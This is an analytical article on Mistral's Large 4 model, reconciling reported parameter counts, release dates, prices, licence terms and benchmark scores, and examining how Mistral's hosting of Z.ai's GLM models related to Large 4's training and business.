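Some reports give Large 4 49 billion active parameters and others 52 billion, and both figures are correct. Mistral's documentation gives 49 billion out of 1.05 trillion in total. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4* that the larger figure also counts the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back. Mistral used the larger figure in the name of the download, which ends in "A52B", and others copied it from there, including Unsloth in its repackaged version, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*.

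The context window is one million tokens, according to Mistral's documentation and changelog. Le Fil IA noticed that Artificial Analysis listed 524,000 and suggested that the figure came from an earlier preview. That is plausible, because 524,288 is half of 1,048,576, the power of two that developers usually round to a million.

The weights came out on 29 October, the date of the Hugging Face announcement, *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026). Le Fil IA had given 26 October as the planned date, while Franzen and *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October. In its preview post, Mistral promised the weights only for the end of the month, so it kept that promise, though the release came two or three days after the dates given in the press.

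Mistral gives the number of Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips used for training as 3,800. Franzen's 4,000 is probably the same number rounded up.

### Large 4 beside GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was the version of GLM on Mistral's platform when Large 4 arrived, and Mistral priced its own model just below it.

| | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1,050 billion | 753 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | About 40 billion |
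| New input, per million tokens | $1.36 | $1.40 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.18 | $4.40 |
| Example coding session | $1.31 | $1.35 |

These are list prices, and GLM's cached input is at the later price. Mistral halved the price of Large 4 for the first two weeks, which brought the example session down to 65 cents. Maier still quoted $0.70 for input and $2.10 for output on 9 November, almost three weeks after the discount should have ended. Mistral may have extended the discount, or Maier may have rounded the launch prices.

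Large 4's licence is stricter than the one that let Mistral host GLM-5.2. Under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified MIT licence, companies may download Large 4, change it and use it commercially, but anyone selling access to it as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Z.ai would therefore need Mistral's agreement to host Large 4 the way Mistral hosted GLM-5.2.

For other companies, the terms look looser than those of Medium 3.5, which excluded businesses above a revenue limit. Cornelißen found the new licence more generous than many had feared. A large manufacturer can run Large 4 in its own data centre without paying Mistral, so it has one less reason to prefer GLM.

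### Preview scores and final scores

Mistral improved Large 4 between the preview and the release of its weights. It said three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. The model also used 30% fewer output tokens on that test. GLM-5.3 scored 40%.

The table gives the results in Mistral's two posts that compare Large 4 directly with GLM-5.3. Other organisations did the testing, but Mistral chose which results to publish.

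| Test | Tester | Version of Large 4 | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings of code, from 1 to 5 | Surge AI, with Mistral | Preview | 3.74 | 3.60 |
| Blind choice between two answers | Surge AI | Final | Preferred in 64% | Preferred in 36% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | Final | 41% | 40% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, on whether a project would accept the code | Cognition | Final | 19.7% | 17.8% |
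| Cyber Index, on finding and fixing security flaws | Artificial Analysis | Final | 51% | 36% |

Large 4 is ahead in every row, though by only one point on Terminal-Bench. Mistral described Large 4's 48% on the Coding Agent Index, a composite from Artificial Analysis, as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3. Large 4's lead on the Cyber Index is large, but two other Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, scored higher.

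The final model's 48% on the Coding Agent Index is slightly below the 49.8% Mistral had reported for the preview, probably because the testing setup changed. The preview figure was the plain average of 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. If the index still works that way, a final score of 48% with 41% on Terminal-Bench means that the other two scores fell by an average of about nine points. Three weeks of training aimed at coding are unlikely to have caused that. Mistral took the preview figures from private tests that Artificial Analysis ran before it launched the setup publicly, and later labelled the preview's Terminal-Bench score as self-reported. The 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench may be inexact for the same reason.

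Large 4 is further behind on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index. Three days after the preview, Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it scored 38. This was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, but open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher. The final version scores 26 and ranks tenth of 23 in the comparison Maier cites.

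The fall from 38 to 26 almost certainly reflects a harder test. The 26 is from version 5.0.1 of the index, on which Medium 3.5 scores 5. Mistral improved greatly on its previous flagship but still didn't catch up with the leading Chinese models. According to Maier, Mistral acknowledges this gap in its model card. It did catch up with Z.ai's current model in coding, which was the main reason to offer GLM-5.2 in August.

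### The cost of running it

LeMagIT's criticism of Large 4's inference cost dates from the preview, which Artificial Analysis found very wordy, as Le Fil IA reported.

The final version addresses part of this criticism, using 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index. Because the list prices are so close, the same task would cost about half as much on Large 4 if the mix of new, cached and output tokens is similar. The saving would be smaller if the reduction were mostly in cached tokens, which cost a tenth as much as new input.

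Companies that run Large 4 themselves still need a lot of hardware. It does over a fifth more arithmetic per token than GLM-5.3. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 1,050 GB, which leaves only 78 GB free on a server with eight H200s, compared with 375 GB for GLM. Mistral also published a compressed version that needs a little over half the memory, but designed it for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

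### When Mistral started training

Franzen reported that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch over roughly two months. Two months before 6 October is 6 August, which is five days before the hosting announcement and, by coincidence, the date on Mistral's documentation page for GLM-5.2.

This count can't settle the order by itself. "Roughly two months" could mean seven weeks, which would put the start on 18 August, or ten weeks, which would put it on 28 July. But Mistral can't have finished the preview version on the morning it opened to the public. Surge AI's annotators had to rate its answers, Artificial Analysis had to test it, and Mistral had to set it up for customers. If that took two weeks, training began around 23 July. (Mistral did go on training after the preview, but on later versions.)

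The reported two months could plausibly cover the whole job, so there is no need to assume they left out a long earlier phase. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If each chip managed 500 trillion useful operations a second, about a fifth of its peak, 3,800 chips would process about 33 trillion tokens in 60 days, more than twice the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

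Mistral must have started preparing well before the training, because it had to install the chips, choose a design, test it on smaller models, and collect and clean text in more than 160 languages. The hosting announcement therefore can't have caused the main run, even if the run began a week later.

The design of Large 4 also suggests that Mistral's engineers started from their own previous model, Mistral Large 3, the flagship of December 2025. Large 4 sends each token to four of 128 experts and one shared expert. Large 3 also has 128 experts, whereas GLM-5.2 has 256. Mistral could have chosen 128 again for unrelated reasons, but reuse of the earlier design is the simplest explanation.

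In June, Mistral planned to offer early access to its promised summer model in July, but a model whose training began in late July or August couldn't have been ready by then. On 16 June, leo (2026) claimed in *SCOOP*, a post on X, that Mistral would release a "Mistral Large 4" within weeks, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. Large 4 came out almost four months later, with a context window about four times as long.

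The leak may have been wrong. Alternatively, Mistral may have trained Large 4 earlier than the count suggests and spent the late summer improving it. Or it may have had another model in June, been unhappy with it and started again. The last possibility would explain the most, including why Mistral wanted a strong coding model from another company in August, but there is no direct evidence for it. In all three cases, Mistral was working on a new flagship before it hosted GLM.

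### What GLM could have contributed

From August to October, customers with long coding jobs could use GLM-5.2 on Mistral's platform while Mistral had no comparable model of its own. The hosting may have given the company time to finish Large 4 without losing those customers, which is the most plausible way it helped.

However, Mistral kept adding GLM models while preparing to release Large 4, rather than treating them as a stopgap. It added GLM-5.3 eight days before its own preview and GLM-5.3 Flash on 22 October, a week before it published Large 4's weights.

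Revenue from GLM can't have paid for Large 4. Even if Mistral had immediately won traffic worth 1% of OpenRouter's volume, the generous assumption used earlier, GLM would have brought in about $5 million by 6 October, before the cost of the machines that served it. At $3 per chip per hour, running 3,800 chips for 60 days costs about $16 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

The September fundraising was roughly 200 times larger than that bill, but it came too late to explain the start of training, because Mistral already had the chips and was probably several weeks into the run. The money could have helped with the later reinforcement learning and with serving the model. Investors may have liked the hosting business, since it gave Mistral more to sell from its data centres. But Mistral announced the round between three and seven weeks after it started hosting GLM, and rounds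 of that size usually take longer to negotiate, so GLM was at most a late addition to the pitch.

Mistral's engineers probably applied some of what they learned from serving GLM-5.2 to serving Large 4. Those lessons would have come too late to shape the model's design, which they had to settle before the main training run.

Mistral is unlikely to have trained Large 4 on customers' GLM traffic. GLM-5.3 was generally available, so it wasn't covered by the exception that lets Mistral train on data from experimental and preview models. The exception did cover the Large 4 preview, and Mistral says it used feedback on the preview in the last three weeks of training.

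In its preview post, Mistral wrote that it had worked with companies in finance, manufacturing, shipping and other industries to train Large 4, using the same training environment it sells as Forge. It mentioned GLM only as a competitor in the tests. Mistral also describes Large 4 as trained from scratch with a "clear lineage", which rules out starting from Z.ai's weights. Those words don't strictly exclude training on some of GLM's answers, but nobody has produced evidence that Mistral did so.

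The two projects probably ran in parallel. Both needed the data centres Mistral was building and gave customers a reason to use them.

### Ecosia leaves

News of Ecosia's move to another supplier came around 9 October, three days after the preview. Ecosia's chief executive expected the move to halve the cost.

Ecosia must have made most of its decision to leave before it could try Large 4, so its departure is better evidence about the hosting than about that model.

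Mistral's prices may explain why hosting GLM didn't keep Ecosia as a customer. If Ecosia had been paying the list price for Medium 3.5, switching to GLM-5.3 on Mistral's platform would have saved it 7% on new input and 41% on output, so it could not have halved its bill for those tokens. Ecosia also wanted Qwen and Kimi, but the only third-party models in Mistral's changelog up to late October are from Z.ai. On 22 October, Mistral added GLM-5.3 Flash, which costs about a tenth as much as Medium 3.5 for input and a fifteenth as much for output. For a customer that cared mainly about price, this was a much better offer than GLM-5.3 or Large 4, but it came two weeks too late for Ecosia.

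One customer can't show how many others stayed because of GLM.

### GLM-5.4 joins Large 4

On 2 December, Mistral began hosting GLM-5.4 on the day Z.ai released it. Almost five weeks earlier, Mistral had released the weights of its own Large 4, which was level with GLM-5.3 in coding. It presented GLM-5.4 as another option alongside Large 4 "for both coding and deep agentic work", without recommending one over the other.

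GLM-5.4 is the first model with Z.ai's Loop Transformer design, which sends each token through 28 layers twice. This adds processing steps without adding weights. If the other 50 layers run once, each token passes through 106 layers instead of 78, or about a third more. (Mistral's post lists 750 billion "active" parameters, which must be the total.) Mistral kept the price at GLM-5.3's level, so it probably makes less profit on each token than before.

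The new design makes it more likely that Mistral had help before the release. Its engineers couldn't just load new weights into their GLM-5.3 setup, because the serving software also had to handle the loop. Z.ai may have given Mistral early access or added support to the open-source software that many hosts use. Either way, Mistral was putting engineering work into Z.ai's next model while promoting its own.

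Mistral lists GLM-5.4 as available only on its EU endpoints. Customers can buy it by the token, through committed usage, or as dedicated capacity. The last two options now let them reserve capacity in advance and run a Chinese model on it, which partly answers a question Mistral left open in August. Mistral has not confirmed that European Compute Units count towards such a commitment.
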